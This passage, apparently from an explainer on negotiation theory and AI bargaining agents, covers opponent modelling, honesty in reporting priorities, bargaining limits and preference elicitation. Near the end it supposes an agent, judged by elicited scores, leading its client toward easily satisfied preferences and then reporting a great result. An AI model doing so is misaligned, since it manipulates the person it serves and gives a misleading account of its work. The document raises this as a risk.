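The claimant, who moved by $7,000 compared with the insurer's $14,000, gets $1,000 more than at the midpoint. Thiessen and Holt designed the rule to discourage people from holding back, and there is evidence that holding back is a problem. *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* (Gabuthy and Marchand, 2004) reports a 40-round bargaining experiment with a sealed-bid system that settles a case whenever the two bids fall within a set range. The settlement rule encouraged people to take more aggressive positions because they expected the algorithm to close the gap for them.

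Smartsettle's weighting may reduce this, but under the formula in the example, a party that doesn't move at all in the last session gets the entire overlap, provided the other side moves far enough. That could reward someone who made a fair bid early on, or someone who made an outrageous bid and kept to it. A party that doesn't move does risk getting no deal.

Smartsettle ONE has been used to settle at least one real court case. According to Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*, a trainer in Britain was claiming about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. Telephone mediation with a court official had failed, and the court had scheduled a hearing. The mediator Graham Ross, who had been working with the Smartsettle team, introduced the parties to the software, and they used it to settle the three-month dispute in less than an hour. That is useful for a small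 claim, but the parties were only dividing a sum of money.

The demonstration of the multi-issue version was more ambitious but less binding. *BREXIT 2.0 Negotiation Simulation with Smartsettle Infinity* (Holt, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes using it to simulate talks on seven Brexit issues between the United Kingdom, the EU member states and the European Parliament. Conference attendees played the member states, and software played the other two parties. The organisers inferred all three parties' preferences from public information on the internet, so the deal was efficient only if they had guessed right.

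### Working out priorities from offers

Inspire and Smartsettle need both sides to share their preferences with the same neutral software. An agent that bargains for one side usually doesn't know the counterpart's preferences, because the counterpart has good reason to keep them private. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers have tried to get around this by having the agent treat each offer it receives as evidence of what the counterpart wants. The agent builds up its estimate as the talks go on.

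Researchers have done much of this work through the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which started in 2010. In its classic format, two programs take turns making offers on a fixed list of issues before a deadline. Each program knows how every possible deal scores for its own side, but not for the other. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) divides the methods for estimating the other side's scores into those based on counting and those based on Bayesian learning.

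The counting methods assume that people ask most often for what they want most. Suppose the employer's agent receives six offers from the candidate.

| Offer | Flexibility | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Full | High |
| 2 | Full | High |
| 3 | Full | Middle |
| 4 | Full | Middle |
| 5 | Full | Low |
| 6 | Partial | Low |

Full flexibility appears in five of the six offers, so the agent infers that it is the candidate's favourite option on that issue. To judge how much each issue matters, the agent can compare one batch of offers with the next, as the model in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) does. The candidate asks for full flexibility in all of the first three offers and two of the last three. They ask for a high salary in two of the first three and none of the last three. They are conceding much faster on salary, which suggests that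 it matters less to them. The agent can then offer flexibility and ask for a lower salary in return.

*ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competitive agent that still relies on this simple idea. The agent updates its counts with every offer, estimates what each possible deal is worth to the other side, and uses the estimates to decide when to concede.

Bayesian methods start with a list of hypotheses about the counterpart and update the probability of each as offers arrive. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) describes a method in which one set of hypotheses covers every way the counterpart might rank the issues. The method turns each ranking into weights that add up to 1. With two issues, the more important gets 2/3 and the less important 1/3. These weights are crude, but a rough ranking is often enough to find a good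 trade. Other hypotheses cover which options the counterpart prefers within each issue, such as whether it wants a number to be high, low or in between.

Offers can't test a ranking on their own, because the agent doesn't know how good a deal the counterpart was aiming for. Hindriks and Tykhonov fill the gap by assuming that the counterpart starts with its ideal deal and concedes gradually. In their simplest version it gives up 5% of the maximum score each round, so its offer in round *t* should be worth about 1 − 0.05*t* to it. The agent then asks how well each ranking fits this expectation. If an offer would be worth *u* under some ranking, and the expected value is *u′*, the probability of that offer under that ranking is proportional to

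exp(−(*u* − *u′*)² / 2σ²)

where σ reflects how unsure the agent is about the pace of concessions. A ranking under which the offer would be oddly generous or oddly greedy loses credibility.

For example, an employer's agent might start by giving equal probability to "flexibility matters more" and "salary matters more" as the candidate's ranking, with a σ of 0.1. In round 4, the candidate asks for full flexibility and a salary 40% of the way up the range. The agent predicts an offer worth 0.8 to the candidate. If flexibility matters more, the offer is worth 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8, which matches the prediction. If salary matters more, it is worth only 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, a surprisingly large concession for round 4. Under the formula, the offer is about 7.4 times as likely if flexibility matters more, so the probability of that ranking rises from 50% to 88%. If the candidate then asks in round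 6 for full flexibility and a salary 10% of the way up, the probability passes 99%.

The speed is impressive, but it depends on the assumption about concessions. A candidate who opened with a high salary demand just to have something to give away would lead the agent to the wrong ranking just as fast, and software can exploit this weakness on purpose.

Baarslag and colleagues report that in experiments, agents with models of the other side have reached more efficient outcomes than human negotiators. They also call the standard term, "opponent model", a little misleading, because some researchers use these models to maximise the joint score. But agents can model more than priorities. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* lists the counterpart's private deadline and its reserve price, the worst price it would accept, among the things researchers try to estimate. Knowing the counterpart's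 priorities helps an agent find the 70/70 deal, but an agent that knows the reserve price can also tell that the counterpart would accept 42.

### What the software took for granted

An agent facing a person would have much less to learn from than an agent in a contest between programs. Baarslag and colleagues note that two people may exchange as few as ten offers in a negotiation, while two programs may exchange thousands in less than a minute. Counting works badly with so few offers. Bayesian learning needs fewer because it assumes more about how the counterpart behaves, and Hindriks and Tykhonov designed their version for negotiations of about 5 to 30 moves. People make up for having few offers by talking about what they want, but these programs couldn't follow the conversation.

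All of the systems also needed someone to specify the issues in advance. Inspire's designers picked the four issues and wrote the menus. Adjusted Winner needs a list of items before anyone can assign points to them. Thiessen and McMahon left the list to the parties and a trained facilitator, and admitted that drawing it up was "far from trivial".

The software also needed to know how much each deal was worth to the people it served. Contest organisers give each agent a score sheet, but outside a contest the scores have to come from the principal. Thiessen and McMahon observe that many decision-makers have great difficulty saying how much one issue matters relative to another, and that preferences may change radically during a negotiation as people learn more. A post-settlement proposal based on earlier preferences may therefore no longer be an improvement, which is perhaps another reason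 people turn such proposals down.

Earlier software also usually scores deals too simply. Adjusted Winner and the Bayesian method both value each issue separately and add up the results. For the candidate, though, working from home might remove the need to pay for childcare, which would make a high salary matter less. A fixed set of points cannot express how the value of salary depends on the flexibility they get.

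Follett's quarrel over the library window shows how much a fixed list of options can leave out. If the two readers had assigned points to having the window open, shut or half open, a program could have found the best compromise among the three. It would not have suggested opening a window in the next room, because nobody had listed that option.

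## Why does sharing information create value and also invite exploitation?

Follett and the other reader found the second window because each said what they wanted, and neither had much to gain from lying about a draught. A job candidate has more to lose by being open. If the candidate says that flexibility matters most, the employer can propose the 70/70 trade, but it also knows which issue it can demand the most in return for.

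David Lax and James Sebenius called this the negotiator's dilemma in their 1986 book *The Manager as Negotiator*. *What Does it Mean to Create or Claim Value?* (2007) summarizes their argument and lists tactics for claiming value, including starting high, conceding slowly, concealing information and exaggerating the worth of one's concessions. Concealment and exaggeration hide the differences in priorities that make trades possible. Openness reveals those differences but leaves a negotiator exposed to a hard bargainer. Two open negotiators do well, a hard bargainer does even better against an open one, and two hard bargainers usually do badly. The summary likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. In the job offer, the comparison fits only some kinds of concealment.

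### Reporting priorities, truthfully or not

Suppose the candidate and the employer each report how they divide 100 points between flexibility and salary. As in Adjusted Winner, they then look for an efficient deal that gives both the same number of reported points. If both tell the truth, that deal is the 70/70 trade.

Suppose the employer hears the candidate's honest report and claims to have the same priorities, 70 for flexibility and 30 for salary. There seems to be nothing to trade, and many deals give each side 50 reported points. The employer proposes one in which it takes all the salary and 2/7 of the flexibility. It gets 30 + 20 = 50 points according to its false report, and the candidate gets 5/7 of 70, which is also 50. The deal is worth 70 + 2/7 × 30, or about 79 points, under the employer's real priorities.

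The lie leaves the candidate 20 points worse off than the honest trade would have, while the employer gains only 9. The candidate has no obvious reason to complain, because they really do get 50 points, as many as the even split would have given them.

If each side pretends to have the other's priorities, each ends up with the issue it cares about less. Each has to guess the other's priorities in advance, since neither reports them truthfully. The candidate claims to care most about salary and gets all of it, while the employer claims to care most about flexibility and gets all of that. By their stated priorities, each side earns 70 points, but each actually gets 30, which is 10 fewer than for walking away.

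| Candidate / employer | Employer truthful | Employer feigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate truthful | 70 / 70 | 50 / 79 |
| Candidate feigns | 79 / 50 | 30 / 30 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines that game by the order of four payoffs. A player does best by betraying someone who cooperates, next best when both cooperate, worse when both betray, and worst by cooperating with someone who betrays. In the job offer the last two are reversed, because an honest party facing a liar gets 50 points and two liars get 30 each. That makes it a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. If the two liars can walk away, they get 40 points each, which is still less than 50.

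In chicken, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, whether betrayal is the better choice depends on what a player expects the other to do. If both sides would sign the backwards deal, feigning is better than honesty only when the chance that the other side is also feigning is below 30%. If they would walk away, the threshold rises to about 46%. Within these rules, a candidate who is sure the employer will feign does best by telling the truth and taking 50, so a reputation for feigning could help the employer. Outside the rules, the candidate could disbelieve the employer and bargain as if the employer cared about pay.

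The temptation to lie is also fairly small. Any penalty of more than about 9 points would make honesty the best choice against either kind of counterpart. The penalty might be a damaged reputation, or a contract that the candidate can cancel on discovering the lie.

The game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma if the choice is between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. Suppose a candidate reveals both their priorities and their 40-point alternative to an employer that reveals neither. The employer can then push for the 42/82 deal. If both sides stay silent, neither sees a trade and they settle for 50/50. By keeping quiet, the employer gets 82 instead of 70 with an open candidate, and 50 instead of 42 with a silent one. The same holds for the candidate, so both keep quiet and each gets 50 points instead of 70. Silence is still safer than lying, because two silent parties get the even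 split, while two liars can each end up with the terms they value less.

*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) reports two experiments with people, one small and one large, which suggest that negotiators do worse when they reveal their preferences. Experienced negotiators beat naive ones by a wide margin, especially when the issues were mostly distributive and the incentives were large. The theory behind the experiments predicts that in mainly integrative tasks, sharing the same information should help both sides find the best deal. A candidate who discloses priorities therefore takes a bigger risk when there is little to trade and the listener is skilled. Many people who face a capable AI agent will be in the same position as the naive negotiators.

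### A limit on every bargaining procedure

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that for one basic kind of bargain, no procedure can make honesty in both sides' interest without losing some worthwhile deals.

Their case has one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and odds of the other's value. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale makes sense. Both care only about their average gain, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the case also implicitly assumes that neither side can prove its value to the other. Under these conditions, no form of bargaining produces a sale every time the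 buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The result covers haggling, arbitration and sealed bids. Suppose some procedure led to efficient sales even though the parties misstated their values. A referee could then ask both for their real values, work out how each would have misstated them, and impose the same outcome. Neither would gain by lying to the referee, who already makes the misstatements that serve them best. Because of this argument, which economists call the revelation principle, it is enough to show that no procedure based on honest reports can work.

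Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a used machine at anywhere from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. If every worthwhile sale happened, a buyer who values the machine at $60 would get it 60% of the time. A buyer who values it at $61 could pretend to value it at $60, pay the same price and be $1 better off than the $60 buyer in each sale, for an average advantage of 60 cents. To keep the $61 buyer honest, the procedure has to leave them at least 60 cents better off than the $60 buyer. These rewards for honesty accumulate as the buyer's value rises, reaching $18 for a buyer at $60 and $50 for a buyer at $100. The average over all buyers is $16.67, as Core2Learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* derives in general terms, and sellers need the same. But the average gain from all worthwhile sales is also $16.67, so the rewards needed to keep both sides honest are twice what the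 trade produces.

Without an outsider to pay the difference, some good deals have to fail. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure in which both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. For the machine, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which offers rise in a straight line with true values:

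seller's price = 2/3 × seller's value + $25

buyer's bid = 2/3 × buyer's value + $8.33

A seller who values the machine at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33. They don't trade, although a sale at $50 would have left each $10 better off. A buyer who values it at $70 would bid $55, and the sale would go through at $53.33. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, here $25.

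This rule prevents about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. The remaining sales capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure does better in this case.

A cruder method, fixing the price at the midpoint of $50 and letting each side accept or refuse, does almost as well. Neither side has a reason to lie, because nothing they say can change the price. Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculated in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that this method captures 75% of the gains. When both sides' values come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, fixing the price at the average captures at least half of the gains.

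The theorem may not hold when its assumptions aren't met. If every possible buyer values the machine more than every possible seller, any price between the two ranges lets every pair trade. If only a few separate values are possible, a fixed price can sometimes produce every worthwhile sale. The theorem also matters less in a market with many buyers and sellers, where the loss per person shrinks towards zero.

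Joint ownership can also make honest reporting compatible with efficient trade. If the two parties each own half of the machine, neither knows who will end up buying. Overstating its value helps a seller and hurts a buyer, so the incentives to overstate and understate balance, and the Ohio State University notes give a rule under which both parties report honestly and trade efficiently. In logrolling, each side also gives something up and gets something back, but Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, shows that this balance breaks down when each party owns a different asset, because each then knows it is selling one and buying the other. The obstacle disappears only when the assets are complements, worth more together than apart.

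Bundling works better when both sides know the total at stake. In *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016) imagine that Alice has four rugs to sell to Bob. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to him, and both know that each of the four combinations occurs exactly once. Three of the rugs are worth more to Bob than to Alice and should change hands, but neither knows which three. If they haggle over each rug separately, Alice holds out for high prices and some sales that would benefit both of them stall. If she can price packages instead, she might offer the two rugs that are worthless to her plus either of the others, for 15 in all. Bob picks the one he values at 10. He gets rugs worth 22 to him, she gives up rugs worth 8 to her, and each gains 7.

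Alice wouldn't gain by misrepresenting her values here, because both sides already know the total and misrepresentation could only shrink it. The candidate and the employer rarely know the total. Jackson and colleagues argue that it becomes easier to predict as the number of independent issues grows, which would make a long employment contract easier to settle efficiently than a single price.

Language-model agents don't necessarily bargain as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model since superseded, bargain over one item, each knowing only its own limit. They traded about 92% of the time, against a theoretical ceiling of about 74% in related models with partial information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes parties that exploit their private information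 as far as it benefits them, because the Gemini agents conceded more readily. An agent that learned to hold out would probably get better prices but lose more deals.

### Priorities, walk-away values and outside facts

The buyer and seller of the machine conceal their walk-away values, while the job candidate and the employer also conceal their priorities. It matters a great deal whether a negotiator discloses a walk-away value or priorities.

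Sharing priorities creates value because it reveals the 70/70 trade. It can also change how that value is divided, as the feigning employer showed, but mainly when one side is honest and the other isn't.

Revealing a walk-away value mostly affects how the parties divide the value of a deal. If the candidate admits that the other offer is worth only 40 points, the employer learns that it can push the candidate down to 42, but neither side discovers a better package. The exception is when neither side knows whether a deal is possible. The seller at $40 and the buyer at $60 would both have gained from revealing their limits and agreeing on $50. A candidate whose other offer is worth 65 also has reason to say so, because the employer may otherwise waste time proposing packages worth 50. The employer will want to see the written offer, since a candidate whose other offer is worth 40 would also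 like to claim 65.

Deng and colleagues also gave each agent the other's limit. The seller, which made the first offer, then gained an advantage over the buyer. When neither agent had this information, the average price was close to the midpoint and moving first gave no strong advantage.

Sharing a fact about the outside world can both create value and invite exploitation. The Program on Negotiation's *Business Negotiation Strategies* gives the example of Jane, who is selling her car because she is about to move abroad. If she tells buyers this, they know she has a deadline and may wait for her to get desperate. But they may also pay more if they no longer worry that she is trying to get rid of a bad car. In the job offer, suppose the employer plans to close its local office in the spring, which makes flexibility worth far more to the candidate than they realize. Sharing the plan lets both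 sides choose the right package, but an employer that keeps quiet may get the candidate to give up flexibility for little in return.

Sometimes neither side has the facts, so they have to look for them together. For example, the candidate and the employer might investigate whether the job could be done from another city. In *Integrative Negotiation*, Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) model this search as a stage before the parties divide the surplus. Suppose investigating takes each side time worth 5 points and should add 20 points to the deal. If they share the gain equally, each expects to come out 5 points ahead. If the employer is strong enough to take 90% of it, the candidate expects to gain only 2 points for time worth 5, and so won't investigate.

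In the model, more bargaining power can therefore leave a party worse off, because it discourages the other side from searching. A big gap in skill has a similar effect. When one side can gather information much more easily than the other, they disagree about how much to investigate, and the less skilled side's payoff can fall. An AI agent negotiating with a busy person would create such a gap. The parties in the model have no private information to lie about, so the problem arises even between honest negotiators.

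How much an agent reveals may also depend on whether it can send messages. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu had agents bargain over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew what demand to expect. When the agents could exchange numerical offers but no messages, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on both sides. Perhaps the buyer had been losing part of its advantage by revealing information in its messages. But the same restriction moved the split towards the seller for two of Google's Gemini models, so messages don't always weaken the informed side. A more direct test would compare the same agent with and without instructions to disclose its priorities.

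### Taking turns

The most natural precaution is to disclose a little and wait. The candidate could say that flexibility matters more than pay, without saying how much more, and expect something similar in return. If the employer doesn't reciprocate, the candidate has lost little and can stop. Negotiators who expect to trade many small disclosures also have more to lose from being caught in a lie early.

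In the job offer, taking turns has two weaknesses. With only two issues, the first disclosure reveals most of what there is to know, so the candidate can't start small. The employer can also lie. If it falsely answers "flexibility matters most to us too", it seems to have reciprocated, so taking turns does little to protect the candidate, although it does protect against an employer that stays silent.

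O'Connor found that sharing more information went with better understanding only in cooperative pairs. Exchanging confidences may succeed partly because goodwill already exists, so someone who tries it with a hostile counterpart can't count on the same result. It helps to start with statements the other side can check. The candidate can confirm whether the employer has let other staff work from home, but can't look up how many points the employer assigns to the working week.

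Both sides could instead give their priorities to a neutral intermediary at the same time. The employer then couldn't tailor its lie to the candidate's report, though it could still guess the candidate's priorities.

### Several equivalent offers

The candidate's two 70-point packages offer either full flexibility at the lowest salary or 4/7 of that flexibility at the highest. Researchers call such packages multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs). The other side sees both at once and picks one.

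If the employer believes that the candidate values both packages equally, it can work out that 3/7 of the flexibility is worth as much to the candidate as the whole salary range, so the weights are exactly 70 for flexibility and 30 for salary. But the employer can't tell from the packages that the candidate's other offer is worth only 40. By making equivalent offers, the candidate can therefore disclose their priorities, which helps create value, without disclosing their walk-away value, which would mostly help the employer claim value.

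They can also expose a false report. Suppose the employer has claimed to care most about flexibility, and the candidate offers these two packages:

| Package | Candidate | Employer, as reported | Employer, in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest salary, 80% of the flexibility | 56 | 44 | 76 |
| Highest salary, 2/7 of the flexibility | 50 | 50 | 21 |

An employer that reported its priorities truthfully would choose the second package, while one that lied about them would choose the first or find an excuse to refuse both. The candidate does slightly better with the first package, the choice that exposes the employer's lie.

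In six experiments, Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared opening a negotiation with a single package and opening with several packages of equal value to the offerer (*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*). Negotiators who opened with several packages got better results for themselves, and joint outcomes were also higher. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the joint gain to the fact that a set of packages is more likely to include a good starting point for the other side. Recipients also took the choice as a sign that the offerer sincerely wanted an agreement, which made the opening demands more effective as anchors, figures that influence later bargaining by drawing it towards them.

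The experiments give good evidence that equivalent offers help the person who makes them, and show that part of the benefit comes from claiming value. An agent could present three packages that all favour its principal and gain from looking flexible. It could also include a package it knows the counterpart would never accept, to make another look generous.

Medvec and Galinsky point out in *Putting More on the Table* that a candidate using this method first needs a scoring system to compare things as different as pay, location and holidays. An agent that already has its principal's scores can generate equivalent packages with almost no extra work, and could learn a good deal about a counterpart from their choices over several rounds.

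### Betting on a disagreement

When the two sides disagree about a fact, they can write a contingent contract, which ties some of the terms to what happens, so neither has to convince the other. According to Lax and Sebenius, the first systematic work on using differences to design deals began with Sebenius's research in the early 1980s.

Suppose the candidate sees an 80% chance of bringing in a major client within a year. The employer has heard such promises before and puts the chance at 40%. The candidate accepts $6,000 less in fixed pay in return for a $10,000 bonus if the client signs. The candidate values the bonus at $8,000 and so expects to gain $2,000. The employer expects the bonus to cost $4,000 and so also expects to gain $2,000.

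The contract also discourages bluffing. A candidate who privately thought the chance was 30% would be giving up $6,000 for a bonus worth $3,000 on average. Accepting the terms therefore makes the candidate's claim more credible, even if we assume that neither side can prove what it knows.

This works only for claims that a later event can settle, such as whether the client will sign. Nothing will happen in the next year to reveal that the employer never cared about flexibility. The parties must also agree on what counts as success, and the employer shouldn't be able to prevent it, for example by giving the client to somebody else. A candidate with rent to pay may also reasonably refuse to risk $6,000.

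The joint gain from the bonus is also less solid than the one from logrolling. The 70/70 trade makes both sides better off once they carry it out, but a bonus that has no effect on the candidate's work only moves money between them. If the client signs, the candidate gains $4,000 and the employer loses $4,000. If not, the employer gains $6,000 and the candidate loses $6,000. Both expected to profit only because they disagreed about how likely the client was to sign. A bonus that makes the candidate work harder can create real value, but that gain comes from the incentive rather than the disagreement.

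A contingent contract therefore favours whichever side forecasts better, and that side may know something the other doesn't. If the employer has already heard that the client is about to sign with a competitor, the bonus will look generous but cost nothing, and the employer will save $6,000.

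## Can an agent learn what its own client wants?

A candidate who offers two packages of equal value, or gives up fixed pay for a bonus, has some sense of what each option is worth to them. An agent acting for the candidate can use only what the candidate has told it, which may be very little. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for finding out what a principal wants and how much each issue matters to them.

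### What a misreading costs

Suppose the candidate's agent reverses its client's weights and believes salary is worth 70 points and flexibility 30. The employer does put 70 points on salary, so the agent thinks the two sides have identical priorities and nothing to trade. It looks for a deal worth 50 points to each side and accepts 5/7 of the salary range with no flexibility.

| Deal | Agent's estimate for the candidate | Candidate's real score | Employer's score |
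| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5/7 of the salary range, no flexibility | 50 | 21 | 50 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All the flexibility, lowest salary | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The candidate gets 5/7 of 30, or about 21 points, and would have been better off taking the other offer, worth 40. Tougher bargaining wouldn't have helped, because the whole salary range is worth only 30 points to the candidate. Even if the employer had proposed the 70/70 trade, the agent would have scored it at 30 and turned it down.

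The employer doesn't benefit from the mistake either. Because the agent's mistaken weights match the employer's, the employer loses a point for every point the agent thinks it gains. If the agent holds out for more than 40 points, the employer gets less than 60, compared with 70 in the full trade. To the employer, the agent looks just like one lying about its priorities.

The same error that can lead to a bad contract can also cause a pointless deadlock, because it distorts how the agent scores the candidate's other offer. If the other job pays the top of the range and comes with 1/7 of the flexibility, it is worth 40 to the candidate, but the agent values it at about 74. The agent will then refuse almost anything the employer proposes.

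Small errors do less damage. To spot the trade, the agent needs to know only that the candidate cares more about flexibility, relative to pay, than the employer does, so any estimate above 30 for flexibility is enough. Knowing when to refuse takes more precision. An agent that puts flexibility at 90 would propose the right trade but also accept half the flexibility at the lowest salary, which it values at 45. The candidate's real score for that deal would be 35, below the walk-away value.

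### Asking for numbers and asking for choices

The quickest method is to ask the client for the weights directly, as in Adjusted Winner. But an issue's weight depends on the range of outcomes being considered. Suppose the salary range in the job offer is $6,000 wide and worth 30 points to the candidate, and flexibility is worth the other 70. If the employer widens the salary range to $12,000 and every dollar still matters as much, salary is now worth 60 points on the old scale. Rescaled to total 100, the weights become about 46 for salary and 54 for flexibility. But a candidate who interprets the question as "how much do you care about money?" may well answer 30 both times.

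People often find it easier to choose between two concrete packages than to say what one is worth. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), a study of mediated negotiation, separates value queries, which ask what a deal is worth, from comparison queries, which ask which of two deals is worth more. A few comparisons can estimate the candidate's weights quite closely. Each question below offers a choice between some flexibility at the lowest salary and no flexibility at the highest.

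| Flexibility offered at the lowest salary | Candidate prefers | What the agent can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | Flexibility | Flexibility is worth more than 50 |
| Half of it | Flexibility | More than 66.7 |
| 40% of it | Salary | Less than 71.4 |

After three answers, the agent has estimated the weight on flexibility to within five points, though the candidate never had to state a number. The last answer is the least reliable, because the candidate is comparing 28 points with 30 and could easily pick the wrong one. A careful agent would use each answer to adjust its estimate, much as the Bayesian programs used a counterpart's offers, and wouldn't rule out a weight because of one reply.

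The calculation also values each issue separately. If the value of salary depends on flexibility, the agent has to ask about whole packages, and ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 of them. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* points out that a mediator only has to learn enough about one party's preferences to find a deal close to the Pareto frontier. Much of what a principal could say about their preferences is irrelevant to that.

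### Asking when the answer could change the deal

People use agents largely to save time, but every question an agent asks takes up its principal's time. In a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as trading off the quality of a decision against the effort they save. An agent that asks forty questions about a job offer may get an excellent deal but take up so much of the candidate's time that they wish they had negotiated it themselves.

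Tim Baarslag and Enrico Gerding proposed a way for an agent to decide when to ask its principal questions in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015). In their model, the agent starts out unsure what deals are worth to its principal and can ask for more information at any stage, but asking carries a penalty. It asks when the expected improvement in the outcome is greater than the penalty.

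Suppose the employer has offered the even split, which the agent knows is worth 50 points to the candidate. The agent is also considering a package with all the flexibility at the lowest salary, but can't tell whether it is worth 70 or 30. If the two values are equally likely, the package is worth 50 on average, the same as the even split. If the agent asks the candidate first, it can pursue the package if it is worth 70 and otherwise take the even split, for an average of 60. If the interruption is as bad for the candidate as losing 2 points, the net gain from asking is 8 points.

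Now suppose the agent is already 95% sure that the package is worth 70. It would average 68 by going ahead and 69 by asking first, so asking would gain less than the 2 points lost by interrupting the client. Asking would also be a waste if the employer were very unlikely to agree. With a 10% chance of acceptance, the 10-point benefit in the first case shrinks to 1. This is a good reason to put off some questions until the talks have started, when the employer's offers begin to show which packages are realistic.

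The method can reduce an agent's doubt, but it can't correct false confidence. An agent that is wrongly certain the candidate cares most about salary will calculate that asking has no value and accept the 21-point deal.

According to a source quoted by the Financial Times, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is considering how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation. Colliander (2026) reports this in *AI ska förhandla din lön*.

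### The reason behind a demand

Even perfect weights cover only the issues on the list. Suppose the candidate tells the agent they must work from home on Wednesdays, but the employer holds its team meeting in the office that day. If the agent records the demand as a yes-or-no issue, the two sides conflict. But the candidate wants to be home on Wednesdays to collect a child from school at three. If the employer moves the meeting to the morning and lets the candidate leave at two, both get what they need.

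In Fisher and Ury's terms, Wednesdays at home is the candidate's position and the school run is the interest behind it. To learn the interest, the agent has to ask why and interpret a free-form answer. Inspire couldn't do that, and One Accord relied on a trained human facilitator. A language model can ask the question and interpret the answer, then use the reason to evaluate offers nobody anticipated, such as a subsidy for after-school care.

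A language model can also invent a reason for the request. It may assume that the candidate has children, when the candidate spends Wednesdays looking after a parent. The subsidy would then be worthless to the candidate, so an agent should check any reason it has guessed before conceding anything.

### Preferences that form under questioning

So far the candidate has had fixed weights for the agent to discover. But many people have never considered how much pay they would give up to work from home, and they work out an answer when someone asks. The form of the question then influences the answer.

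Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) that the preferences people express can depend on how they are asked. They described two road-safety programmes, one expected to leave 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million, the other 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose between them picked the safer programme. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

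People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they say how much of one attribute would make up for a loss in another. An agent that relies on choices may therefore conclude that a candidate would give up almost any amount of salary for flexibility, while an agent that asks "what salary would make up for losing two days at home?" may find that the candidate values the two much more equally. It isn't obvious which answer to act on, but asking both ways at least reveals the difference, which the agent can then raise with the candidate.

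More worryingly, an agent whose success is measured by the scores it elicits could steer its client toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose an employer is reluctant to raise the salary but willing to offer flexibility. By asking the candidate, "You'd rather have your freedom than a bit more money, wouldn't you?", the agent could raise the weight they give to flexibility and then report an excellent result. The candidate might be perfectly satisfied, since the deal matches the preferences they now express. The candidate could guard against this by stating their priorities before the agent learns what the employer is willing to give.

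### Limits that people refuse to price

Some people won't put a price on certain things. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues use the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. In one of their stories, a hospital administrator must decide whether to pay for a child's transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of an administrator who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. A principal may therefore be offended if an agent asks what they would accept in exchange for something they hold sacred.

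A job candidate might be unwilling to work on a holy day or miss dinner with their children, whatever they were offered in return. The agent should record this as a fixed limit and stop asking what they would trade for it. If the limit concerns the issue that matters most to the candidate, it may not make the deal much worse, because a good trade would have given them most of what they wanted on that issue anyway.

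A limit on the other issue can rule out a good trade. Suppose the candidate says they will never take less than the middle of the salary range. The 70/70 trade is now impossible. If the parties still want equal scores, the best they can do is the even split, at 50 each, so they lose all 40 points of the gain from trading.

People also call things non-negotiable because they expect to haggle. The agent can't tell from the words whether the candidate needs the middle of the range to pay the rent or is just making an opening demand. It could ask whether they would prefer the even split or full flexibility at the lowest salary, to show them what they may be giving up by insisting on that limit. This is a reasonable way to test a limit on money, but it would be a poor way to test one on working on a holy day.

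### Training a model to ask

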